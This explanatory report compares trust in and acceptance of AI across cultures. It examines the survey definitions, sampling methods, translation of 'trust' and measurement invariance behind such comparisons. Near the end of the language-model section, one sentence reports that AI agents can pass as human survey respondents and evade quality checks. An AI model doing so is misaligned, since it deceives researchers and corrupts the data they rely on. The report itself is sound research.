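# Trust in and Acceptance of AI Doing Human Work: Comparing Cultures Beyond the West

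## What it means to trust AI with a human task

How much people trust artificial intelligence (AI), and which kinds of human work they would let it do, vary widely between countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries. In Nigeria, 79 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 28 per cent in Japan and 25 per cent in Finland.

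Willingness to trust a system is one attitude among several, so a gap of that size doesn't show that Nigerians would welcome an AI doctor or that the Japanese are afraid of machines. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, most of them surveys, and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appears more than a hundred times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about it.

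To distinguish the terms, suppose a clinic installs an AI system that asks arriving patients about their symptoms and estimates how urgently each needs a doctor. Until now, a nurse has done this job.

### Trust, trustworthiness, use and fear

Gillespie and many others use a definition of trust from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A patient with chest pain trusts the screening system if she is willing to wait because it has rated her case as not urgent. She is vulnerable because she will suffer if the rating is wrong. Trust in AI is therefore a willingness to rely on an AI system and so be exposed to harm if it fails.

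Much behaviour that looks like trust fails this test. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a coworker he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. Likewise, a patient may answer the system's questions only because there is no other way to see the doctor. Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees are still unwilling to bring it to him. Mayer and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguishes trust from confidence. Trust requires a person to recognise a risk and accept it, while someone who has never considered the alternatives has confidence. The distinction matters for AI because people often use it without knowing. In the 47-country survey, 90 per cent of respondents used social media, and nearly half of all respondents did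 not know that social media rely on AI.

Perceived trustworthiness is the belief that a system is competent, safe and fairly used, and therefore deserves to be relied on. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness between people into ability, benevolence (the other party wishes one well) and integrity (the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable). They add that people differ in their general propensity to trust, before they know anything about the other party. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence does not, because their 1995 definition concerns a party that people perceive "to act and react with volition", and a screening system has no intentions. A patient who worries about motives is probably thinking of the clinic, the health ministry or the company that sold the software. Gillespie and colleagues accordingly asked about two components that suit a machine better,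 its technical ability and whether its use is safe and ethical.

Their results show why surveys need to ask about belief and willingness separately. Across all countries, 58 per cent of respondents saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues' explanation is that relying on a system carries a risk, while thinking well of it does not. The two measures are closely correlated (0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a country can rank quite differently on each. Japan comes 33rd of the 47 countries for perceived trustworthiness, ahead of the United States, Germany and Australia, but second to last for trust. Taken at face value, this suggests that the Japanese public has a middling opinion of the technology and is unusually reluctant to depend on it.

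Using AI is also different from trusting it. Two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly, well above the share willing to trust it, and the correlation between trust and use was a moderate 0.48. People can check a translation or a draft letter before relying on it, so they can use a tool they do not trust much.

People can trust AI and still fear it. Gillespie and colleagues compared the International Monetary Fund's two groups of countries, emerging economies (such as Nigeria, India and Brazil) and advanced economies (such as Japan, Finland and the United States). Trust was 57 per cent in the emerging group and 39 per cent in the advanced one. Worry differed much less, with 56 per cent of people in emerging economies at least moderately worried about AI, against a little over 60 per cent in advanced ones. Survey results also depend on what people are asked to be hopeful or fearful about.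 In September 2026, the Pew Research Center and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries within a week of each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, while Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern. Both findings can be right, since a person may expect AI to put nurses out of work and still believe what it tells her about her own symptoms.

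### Three kinds of acceptance

"Acceptance" is as ambiguous as "trust". *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) adopts a distinction from Koenig (2025), who argued that research on AI acceptance often conflates three questions.

User acceptance is willingness to use an AI system oneself. At the clinic, a patient who accepts the screening system is willing to type her symptoms into it. At this point she mostly cares whether the system is useful and easy to use, and she can judge both for herself.

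Delegation acceptance is willingness to let AI make a decision or do a task that a person used to do. For example, a system might replace a nurse in deciding which patient sees the doctor first. This puts the patient in a weaker position, because she cannot tell whether the system has ranked her correctly against the other patients or whether its designers tuned it to save the clinic money. She has reason to ask who can explain the ranking and who can overrule it. A patient may be happy to use the system but still object to it replacing the nurse.

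Societal acceptance is the judgement that a use of AI is good or tolerable for society as a whole. Should every clinic in the country screen patients this way, given what it would do to nurses' jobs and to old people who struggle with a touchscreen? Someone who never goes to the doctor can hold a firm view on that. So can a patient who found the system quicker than the nurse and nevertheless thinks its spread a bad thing. (Whether a use of AI ought to be accepted is a further question, and no count of opinions settles it alone.)

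Sorting survey questions into these three kinds is often harder than defining the kinds. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, which asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. That is fairly clearly a question of societal acceptance. Gillespie and colleagues asked how far people "accept/approve" the use of AI, which a respondent could answer as a patient or as a citizen. People did not treat this as a repeat of the question on trust, since Finland and Japan had the lowest trust but New Zealand and Australia had the lowest acceptance.

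The largest study of delegation has a similar difficulty. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that 30,994 internet users in 35 countries gave in 2023, and treats delegation as more than acceptance because it means ceding authority. On average, 76 per cent of people would accept an AI companion, 61 per cent an AI adviser on mental health, 50 per cent an AI teacher for their child and 45 per cent an AI doctor. But the statements about the companion and the mental-health adviser began "I would use", and the companion was there "to support me in day-to-day tasks", while the statements about the teacher and the doctor began "I would let". Part of the gap between the roles may therefore reflect the difference between using a tool and handing over a decision, which makes the figures for the teacher and the doctor the safer guide to acceptance of delegation.

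### Assistance and replacement

The clinic could use the screening system in several ways. The system might suggest an order of urgency to the nurse, who then decides. It might decide the routine cases and pass the doubtful ones to her. Or the clinic might replace her with the system. People's attitudes to the first arrangement are weak evidence of their attitudes to the last.

Two of the surveys described medical AI differently. Gillespie and colleagues told respondents that AI in healthcare serves "to inform decisions about how to diagnose and treat patients", which leaves a human professional in charge. Healthcare was the most trusted application in 42 of their 47 countries, ahead of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) and AI in hiring and promotion. Yankouskaya and colleagues analysed responses to "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor",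 which mentions no human professional, and medicine came last of the four roles. The surveys offered different alternatives and used different answer scales, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the first result is not evidence that the public is ready for AI to diagnose patients without a human professional.

Biały and colleagues report the same tendency in the wider literature: people support AI more where they see it as adding to human capacity, and less where they see it as replacing judgement or threatening rights. They give medical diagnosis as an example of greater support, and security or surveillance as an example of less. These uses differ in far more than the amount of human judgement involved, so the cause is somewhat uncertain. A better test would keep the task the same and change only how much of it the machine does. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues come closer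 to this in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, which compares Arab and British respondents' views of AI at different levels of automation and criticality (how much is at stake).

AI meant to assist workers can end up replacing them. Two-thirds of the employees in the 47-country survey said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and a nurse who approves every AI suggestion has in effect stopped screening. Replacement also assumes that someone was already doing the task. Where a clinic has never had a nurse to spare for screening, patients choose between AI screening and none, so their acceptance of AI may reflect the lack of an alternative more than trust in the technology.

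### A narrow base of evidence

Most of what psychologists know about human judgement comes from studying a small part of humanity. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) calls these people WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It cites an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96 per cent of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. The United States alone accounted for 68 per cent of subjects. In the top journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples included only psychology undergraduates.

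Henrich and colleagues argue that researchers can reasonably generalise from a narrow sample if either there is good evidence that populations vary little on what is being studied, or the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. Their review found that WEIRD subjects often meet neither condition and are frequently outliers, in domains from fairness and moral reasoning to visual perception.

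National figures for trust in AI range from 25 to 79 per cent, and Western countries are mostly towards the bottom. Of the 24 least trusting countries in the 47-country survey, 21 are in Europe, North America or Australasia. These differences in average trust are harder to manage because the same things do not seem to raise and lower trust everywhere. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with a chatbot and found that design choices which foster trust in one country may reduce it in another, which tests on Americans alone would not have shown.

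The old imbalance persists in research on AI, though in a milder form. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28 per cent concerned the United States, about 8 per cent China, 6 per cent Japan and 6 per cent Australia. Only a tenth compared several countries.

The WEIRD critique is easy to overstate. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, and they take no position on whether the differences come from upbringing, environment or even genes. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the imbalance does damage. But taking economic games as their example, they argued that people in different societies may behave differently because they understand the situation differently, even without any deep difference in psychology. The same could happen with the clinic. One respondent may picture a tablet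 in a well-staffed city hospital and another a phone line in a district with no doctor, and they may disagree about AI only for that reason.

### Country, culture and "the West"

Most comparisons of cultures actually compare countries, because survey companies collect their data by country. But a country is a poor stand-in for a culture, since many cultures can exist within one country. Nigeria, for example, has hundreds of languages and large Christian and Muslim populations. A national average also reflects the country's income, laws, schools and hospitals, and which people there answer surveys, as well as whatever culture its people share.

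Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted their results for six characteristics of the respondents, including gender, optimism and trust in online information. The most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points, which they take as a sign that "contextual or cultural factors" have a separate influence. Something else about the countries evidently matters, but the adjusted results don't show whether it is a shared set of values or the length of the wait to see a doctor.

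Flanders and Nungsari sorted 40,960 people from 24 national samples into eleven profiles based on their values and social position, but not their opinions of AI. Favourable views of AI ranged from 49 per cent in the least favourable profile to 62 per cent in the most favourable, and most of the disagreement was within profiles. If people with similar values disagree this much about AI, a single national figure can hardly describe a culture's view.

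Dividing countries into "the West" and "the rest" is cruder still, because attitudes to AI vary widely within both groups. More than half of Norwegians are willing to trust AI, compared with only a quarter of Finns. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Norway's figure may reflect training in AI, its adoption at work and trust in the government's use of it, none of which is unique to Norway. In Asia, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on the field, puts Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world, while Japan is close to the bottom for trust.

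Japan and Nigeria, both outside the West, differ more from each other than Japan does from most Western countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a similar split when they had people in ten countries chat with the same chatbot and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Nigeria, India, Egypt, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, and 3.29 across Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany. This grouping follows the divide between advanced and emerging economies rather than one between East and West, but it is only suggestive, since most of the countries had 100 participants each.

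## Who is asked: samples and interviews outside the West

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each of 47 countries. A percentage based on a random sample of a thousand people will usually fall within about three points of the true figure, even in a country as large as India. But samples are often only partly random. Some pollsters knock on doors in villages, while others invite people who have signed up online to take surveys, and in poorer countries the two methods reach very different respondents.

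### From a population to a percentage

A survey's population, meaning the people its results should describe, can vary between countries as well as between surveys. Ipsos (2026), a market-research company that surveyed 32 countries about AI, interviewed adults of all ages in India but only people aged 21 to 74 in Indonesia. The Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, interviews people aged 15 and older.

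Pollsters need a sampling frame, a list or map from which to choose people. In the Gambia, Gallup used the 2013 census as its frame, divided the country into 12 strata by region and population size, and interviewed 1,008 people face to face in clusters within them (*Gambia 2025 Methodology*, 2026). In this kind of design, pollsters randomly choose small areas, then households, then one person in each household. A census from 2013 can miss newer settlements. In the United Kingdom, Gallup used telephone numbers instead and completed 1,011 interviews, about 65 per cent of them from mobile numbers and the rest from landlines (*United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland 2025 Methodology*, 2026).

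Both of these are probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, and a given person's chance of joining is unknown. Gillespie and colleagues used panels from the company Dynata and matched each national sample to official figures for age, gender and region. Ipsos used its own online platform, and Dong and colleagues, who studied fear of AI in 20 countries, used a panel run by Toluna.

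A survey answered online can still use a random sample. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which the American respondents mostly answered online. Pew had recruited them by writing to randomly chosen addresses from a postal file that covers at least 90 per cent of the population. Only 11 per cent responded to the recruitment surveys, and after later losses the overall response rate was 3 per cent. A probability sample can therefore also be biased if those who refuse think differently from those who agree, but it doesn't leave people out merely because they never signed up.

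Surveys also differ in how they interview people. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them rich, and interviewed them face to face in ten others, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya. Gallup similarly interviews people in person in most countries and typically uses the telephone in North America, Western Europe, the Gulf and the richer parts of Asia, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), which describes a set of questions within Gallup's World Poll. A face-to-face interview takes about an hour, twice as long as a telephone one, according to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). By contrast, the United Nations Development Programme mostly dialled random telephone numbers for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), including in South Africa and Tunisia, and used web panels recruited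 by probability methods in Germany and the United States.

In-person interviews can include people who have no telephone or cannot read. But the interview method then varies with the country's wealth. If people answer more positively in person than by telephone, the results will show a difference between poor and rich countries that has nothing to do with AI. Online panels at least use the same method everywhere.

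Some people whom pollsters reach still drop out of the results. They refuse a question, stop partway through, or are not asked about AI because they have never heard of it. Researchers then weight the answers so that groups with too few respondents count for more. Pew weights its American sample by education, race, frequency of internet use and many other characteristics. Weighting works only for characteristics that the researchers have measured, and only if the sample includes enough people from the underrepresented groups.

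### Online panels in India, Nigeria and Indonesia

Gillespie and colleagues call their samples nationally representative, meaning by age, gender and region. They acknowledge that their samples from emerging economies tend to contain too many graduates, while in most advanced economies the share of graduates broadly matches the population. In India, 87 per cent of respondents had a degree, and in Nigeria 78 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Germany. Respondents in Nigeria, Egypt and China also tended to be more urban than the population, and older people were hard to find in several countries. In China, for instance, people over 65 made up 10 per cent of the sample instead of the expected 17 per cent.

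Only about 1 per cent of the Indian sample, or roughly ten people, had no more than a lower secondary education. Weighting their answers more heavily could not make ten members of an online panel representative of all the Indians who left school early.

When Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained. This is good evidence that the panels' surplus of graduates did not create the gap. It is much weaker evidence about people outside the panels, because a Nigerian without a degree who answers online surveys may not think like one who has never used the internet.

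Ipsos interviewed about 500 people in Indonesia and 1,000 in India, and did not survey Nigeria. Suresh Ramalingam, the chief executive of its Indian branch, said that the Indian respondents were more urban and from a "higher socio economic class". According to the company's report on India (Ipsos, 2026), all of them were "affluent Indian online consumers" from "NCCS A", the top band of a classification that Indian market researchers use.

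In Ipsos's Indian sample, 82 per cent said they understood what AI is. Poushter and colleagues found that only 46 per cent of the Indians Pew interviewed in person a year earlier had heard or read even a little about AI. Another 35 per cent had heard nothing, and the rest gave no answer. Awareness may have grown in the meantime, and the questions were different, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed.

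| Survey | Method in these countries | India | Nigeria | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Online panel | 87% have a degree | 78% have a degree; more urban than the population | Not surveyed |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Online | About 1,000 people of high social class, more urban | Not surveyed | About 500 people aged 21 to 74 |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | Face to face | 35% had heard nothing about AI | 32% had heard nothing | 43% had heard nothing |

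### How far a panel can miss

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an online panel can reach 30 per cent of a country's adults, and 70 per cent of those people trust AI. Among the other adults, only 45 per cent do. The panel will report that 70 per cent of the country trusts AI. The true figure is

0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 45 = 52.5 per cent.

This is coverage bias. It equals the share of people missed times the difference in opinion between those reached and those missed: 0.70 × 25 = 17.5 points. Interviewing ten thousand panel members instead of one thousand would not reduce it.

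In a second hypothetical country, the two groups hold the same opinions, but the panel can reach 95 per cent of adults. The panel again reports 70 per cent, and this time the true figure is almost 69 per cent. The panels would show the two countries tied when they are really 16 points apart. Coverage bias is therefore worse for comparisons than an error that affects every country equally, which would leave the ranking intact. The error in the first country is about as large as the 18-point gap in trust that Gillespie and colleagues found between emerging and advanced economies.

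The size of the error in real countries depends on how far people inside and outside the panels disagree, which can't be measured from the panels alone. Some evidence hints that panels overstate enthusiasm in poorer countries. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI, and that people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among graduates. The bias could run the other way on particular tasks, since a villager who lives far from any doctor may be keener on an AI doctor than a graduate in the capital is. Panels seem more likely to overstate than understate enthusiasm on general questions about AI, but the size of the error is too uncertain to justify subtracting 17.5 points from Nigeria's score.

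### People who have not heard of AI

Pollsters who do reach the whole population face another problem, because many people have never heard of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 49 per cent of Kenyan adults had heard or read nothing about it. Yet 91 per cent said whether its growing use in daily life made them more concerned, more excited or equally both. At least 40 per cent must therefore have described their feelings about a technology they had heard nothing about. They may have been thinking of computers in general, or trying to help the interviewer by giving an answer.

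Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup first asks people in its 2026 World Poll whether they have heard of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who have not. People who have heard of AI but do not use it are still asked about their attitudes. Before the poll, Gallup tested draft questions in long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that many non-users gave reasoned answers. One in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Forty-eight interviews cannot show how well non-users understand the questions across 140 countries, and Gallup planned to keep checking this.

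Skipping people is sensible, but it changes what a percentage means. The World Values Survey provides a real example. In most countries, its question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity has a separate answer for people who have not heard of AI. Flanders and Nungsari give the counts for their 40,960 respondents, whose countries include Nigeria and Indonesia but not India:

| Answer | People | Share of everyone |
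|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 19,389 | 47.3% |
| Unfavourable | 14,414 | 35.2% |
| Had not heard of AI | 4,730 | 11.5% |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 4.8% |
| No answer, or not asked | 464 | 1.1% |

Of the 33,803 people who gave a view, 57 per cent were favourable, but they made up only 47 per cent of everyone in the samples. Someone could truthfully report either that a clear majority thinks AI is good for humanity or that less than half does. (These are unweighted counts, but weighting moves both figures by less than half a point.) Neither percentage predicts what the other 7,157 people will think once they have a view. If all of them came to dislike AI, the favourable share of the full samples would stay at 47 per cent, and if all of them came to like it, that share would rise to 65 per cent.

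The choice of whom to count can also change which countries look most favourable to AI. Flanders and Nungsari put Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco in one group, and ten mostly richer countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States, in another. Among people with a view, 66 per cent in the first group were favourable, against 61 per cent in the second. But of those who either gave a view or had not heard of AI, only 82 per cent in the first group gave a view, against 94 per cent in the second. Multiplying each group's two averages gives a favourable share of roughly 54 per cent in the first group and 57 per cent in the second, which reverses the order. The calculation is approximate, because it uses averages for whole groups of countries, but the first group's five-point lead among people with a view does not hold among the public as a whole.

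Even the count of people who have not heard of AI is unreliable. The Moroccan and Singaporean samples include no such people, which is hard to believe of Morocco. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that translation or the design of the questionnaire may be responsible. "Don't know" answers are equally hard to interpret, since some people who give them have heard of AI and are undecided, while others may not want to admit that they haven't heard of it. In one country, counting these people as having no view changes the share of people with a view by 32 points.

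### Student samples

Much academic research outside the West samples the students whom researchers can most easily reach, rather than using panels or national samples. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) ran an Arabic-language survey of computing students at four public universities, two in Saudi Arabia and one each in Kuwait and Jordan. They collected 319 responses in class and kept 202 after removing incomplete and invalid ones. The results on trust come from the 198 students who had used AI tools; the other four had only heard of them.

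These students can't represent their countries, and differences between the national averages could come from the mix of men and women in each sample or from the courses the students were taking. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.24 in Jordan, 3.20 in Kuwait and 2.93 in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia came last because its women averaged 2.54. Saudi men averaged 3.42, higher than men in Kuwait (3.35) and Jordan (3.28). The Saudi students were taking programming and data structures, whereas some of the Jordanians were in classes on machine learning and AI.

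Student samples are more useful for testing whether a finding from elsewhere always holds. The study repeated an American survey in which women trusted AI more than men did. Among the Saudi students, men trusted AI more than women did, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, so the American pattern is not universal even among computing students. The reason is less certain. Alkhamees and colleagues point to the separate classes for men and women at the two Saudi universities, but these differ from the other universities in many other ways, and the study had no mixed Saudi classes for comparison.

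### Language models as respondents

Good surveys are expensive, so some researchers have tried to do without respondents. In silicon sampling, they give a language model a short description of a person and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would. If this worked across countries, researchers could use it to estimate opinion in parts of the world that pollsters rarely survey.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested the method against the European Social Survey, a probability survey of 30 countries. Wang described 685 real respondents from each country to two small open models (Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B) and compared the models' answers to 42 questions with the respondents' own. The questions covered topics such as trust in parliament, immigration and happiness, but none were about AI.

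Given only a person's age and gender, the Qwen model ranked countries in an order that had almost no relation to the real one. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, but further details about the person brought no consistent improvement. The model's answers mostly reflected a general assumption about each country, and it could hardly distinguish between people in the same country. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was below 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model that used five demographic facts.

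On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. Ten of these used a scale on which a higher number meant less of something, such as less agreement. Most of the prompts gave only a range of numbers, and the model apparently treated higher numbers as meaning more. When Wang kept the model, people and questions the same but described the two ends of the scale in words, the reversal largely disappeared, so the answer format was enough to reverse a ranking of countries.

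Larger models may do better, but these two also did worse than a simple average of the real survey results from a country's neighbours, which had less than a third of the Qwen model's typical error. Using silicon samples to estimate opinion on AI in Nigeria or Indonesia would be riskier still, because a model that relies on assumptions about countries could repeat what people already say about Nigerians or Indonesians. Language models also threaten surveys of real people. Wang cites a 2025 study by Westwood which found that AI agents can pass as human respondents and evade standard quality checks, a danger for online panels but not for door-to-door interviews.

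## Whether the same answer means the same thing in two countries

A Nigerian and a Japanese respondent who both tick "somewhat willing" to trust AI may not mean the same thing, even if pollsters interview a perfect random sample in each country. The two may have different technologies in mind, their questionnaires may differ in translation, or one of them may tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Researchers can find some of these problems before a survey by talking to people, and others afterwards by analysing the answers.

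### What people think the question is about

Gallup conducted 48 test interviews for its 2026 World Poll in November and December 2025 to catch misunderstandings of this kind. According to Lau and Nugroho, local interviewers explored how participants understood each question and arrived at an answer.

The interviewers began by asking what AI meant. Participants mostly talked about chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. This is a problem for research on AI doing human work, because someone thinking of a chatbot that drafts letters is not giving an opinion on software that decides which patient sees the doctor first.

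Gallup then tried defining AI as something that "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking". This definition confused participants more than it helped them. The final version instead lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that vary by country. More people will probably understand this, but respondents in different countries hear slightly different definitions, and the examples steer all of them towards thinking of generative AI. Gallup planned to check whether the answers are comparable.

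Another draft question was whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many participants felt both. One Indian woman described herself as 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people. A British participant was not personally worried, but was worried about people starting their careers. The final questionnaire has separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

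### Translating "trust"

Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers, even within one language. Aquino (2013), in *Investigación sobre la confianza interpersonal en Brasil*, describes a 1983 experiment in which 57 per cent of respondents said that most people can be trusted. When the question also offered the answer that one has to be very careful in dealing with people, only 36.5 per cent chose trust. Translation changes every word, so it creates many more opportunities for answers to shift.

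Researchers often check a questionnaire by back translation. One translator puts the English original into German, another translates it back into English, and a panel compares the two English texts and suggests corrections (Behr and Hanke, 2019). This lets people who know no German look for mistakes, but they are only comparing English with English. An awkward, literal translation can look perfect once it is translated back, while a natural one can look wrong because it uses a different phrase. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr compared the method with native speakers' checks of the translation itself. Back translation caught some problems but raised quite a few false alarms and, more importantly, missed many problems.

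The word "trust" is particularly easy to mistranslate in this way. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) cites work by the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso on two African languages. Translators use *gbekele* for "trust" in Yoruba, but it means dependability. In Tswana they use *tshepa*, which means expecting others to behave responsibly. A back translator could reasonably turn either word into "trust", and the panel would not notice the difference in meaning.

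A question about dependability is closer to measuring perceived trustworthiness than willingness to rely on AI, because dependability is a quality of the system. More people see AI as trustworthy than are willing to trust it, so translating a question about willingness as one about dependability could make a country look more trusting than it is.

Amugongo and colleagues also asked 157 people from 25 African countries, all with a professional or educational interest in AI, what trust meant to them. Many mentioned good intentions, honesty or loyalty. One student described it as having faith that someone will do "their best", even if the outcome is disappointing. A person with this idea of trust may think of the people behind AI when answering a question about it. However, 90 per cent of the respondents had degrees, most had links to two workshops on trust and AI, and the questions were in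 English. The survey had no comparison group from outside Africa, and Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that Western definitions of trust can also involve morality. The survey shows that people mean many things by trust, but not that Africans as a group mean something different from Europeans.

Brazilians appear exceptionally distrustful in the World Values Survey, and Aquino discusses a theory that the Portuguese word for trust, *confiança*, is partly responsible. According to the theory, the English word suggests a personal bond, while *confiança* suggests the mutual obligations of a contract, which are harder to imagine having with people in general. Aquino asked more than 300 online volunteers in Brazil whether most people can be trusted, and what they had been thinking of when they answered. They had understood the question in many different ways, and those who thought of friends and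 family were more likely to say yes. But Aquino also cites a British study with the same result, so at least some of the confusion comes from the question itself rather than the Portuguese word.

One improvement is to specify what AI is being trusted to do. Philosophers often describe trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, but surveys frequently leave out X, according to King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys*. "Would you wait if the system rated your case as not urgent?" leaves less to interpretation than "Do you trust AI?". It also avoids the need for an exact equivalent of "trust" in each language.

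Many survey specialists now prefer team translation. Two people translate the questionnaire independently, then meet with a reviewer to reconcile their versions. Someone makes the final decisions, and the researchers then test the translation on members of the target population and document the process (Behr et al., 2020, *Documenting Survey Translation*). The test matters most for a word like *gbekele*, because it lets ordinary speakers say what they think the question means.

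### Habits of answering

People who understand a question the same way may still use the answer scale differently. Whatever the question is about, some people agree with most statements, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits are called response styles. If they vary between countries, the results will too, even where opinions are the same.

If Japanese respondents choose the middle of the scale more often than Nigerians do, fewer of them will count as willing to trust AI, whatever they think of it. Fewer will also count as unwilling, so researchers can look for this habit by checking both ends of the scale.

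A habit of agreeing is harder to spot if every statement is favourable to AI. Researchers can mix in unfavourable ones, so that people who agree with everything contradict themselves. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, for example, has 12 positive items and 8 negative ones. Gallup's separate questions about feelings allow for mixed emotions, but someone who says yes to everything will give the same answers as someone who is both happy and worried about AI. The rejected question, which made people choose between hope and worry, did not have this problem.

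### Measurement invariance

Researchers can state these problems more precisely with a simple model of how a person answers a survey question:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying attitude + error

Researchers cannot directly observe the underlying attitude, such as a person's trust in AI, so they infer it from the answers to several questions. For each question, the loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer they would expect from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers choose this zero point, often the average in one country. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or a passing mood, and averages out to zero.

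Take two invented countries where people trust AI equally. The average attitude is 0.5 in both, and the loading is 0.8 in both. But the translation in Country B has a slightly warmer word for trust, so its intercept is 3.5 instead of 3.0. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answers are:

Country A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4

Country B: 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.9

Country B looks half a point more trusting, and the whole difference comes from the intercept. The gap can look even larger as a percentage. Suppose a newspaper counts everyone who answers 4 or 5 as trusting AI, and the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About 46 per cent of Country A and 66 per cent of Country B will then appear to trust AI.

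Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group. It comes in levels, each of which adds a requirement and allows a further comparison.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The general structure of the attitude, but no numbers |
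| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude is related to other things, such as age or education |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

The two invented countries have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. If a training course raises trust by one unit, the average answer will rise by 0.8 in both countries, so researchers can compare the effect of training. They just can't compare the averages. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, even the effect of training would appear twice as large in the first. (Strict invariance, a still higher level, also requires the errors to vary equally. Researchers rarely test for it.)

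To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts vary between countries, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. If a restriction makes the model fit the answers much worse, that level of invariance fails. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.010 counts as failure.

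These tests need several questions about the same attitude. With only one question, researchers cannot tell a higher intercept from a more favourable public. This seriously limits research on AI, because many of the best-known figures come from single questions, such as the World Values Survey's question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari found that their results hardly changed when they used only the measures of people's values available in all 24 samples, but they acknowledge that their checks do not show that the questions work equally well in every language.

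### What researchers have tested

In 2025, Talik, Talik and Grassini tested the AIAS-4, a four-item scale of general attitudes to AI, on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. The items had the same structure in all three countries, but their loadings were close enough to equal only after the researchers allowed one item to differ (partial metric invariance). Scalar invariance clearly failed, with a drop in fit of 0.025. The researchers therefore advise against using the scale to compare general attitudes between the countries.

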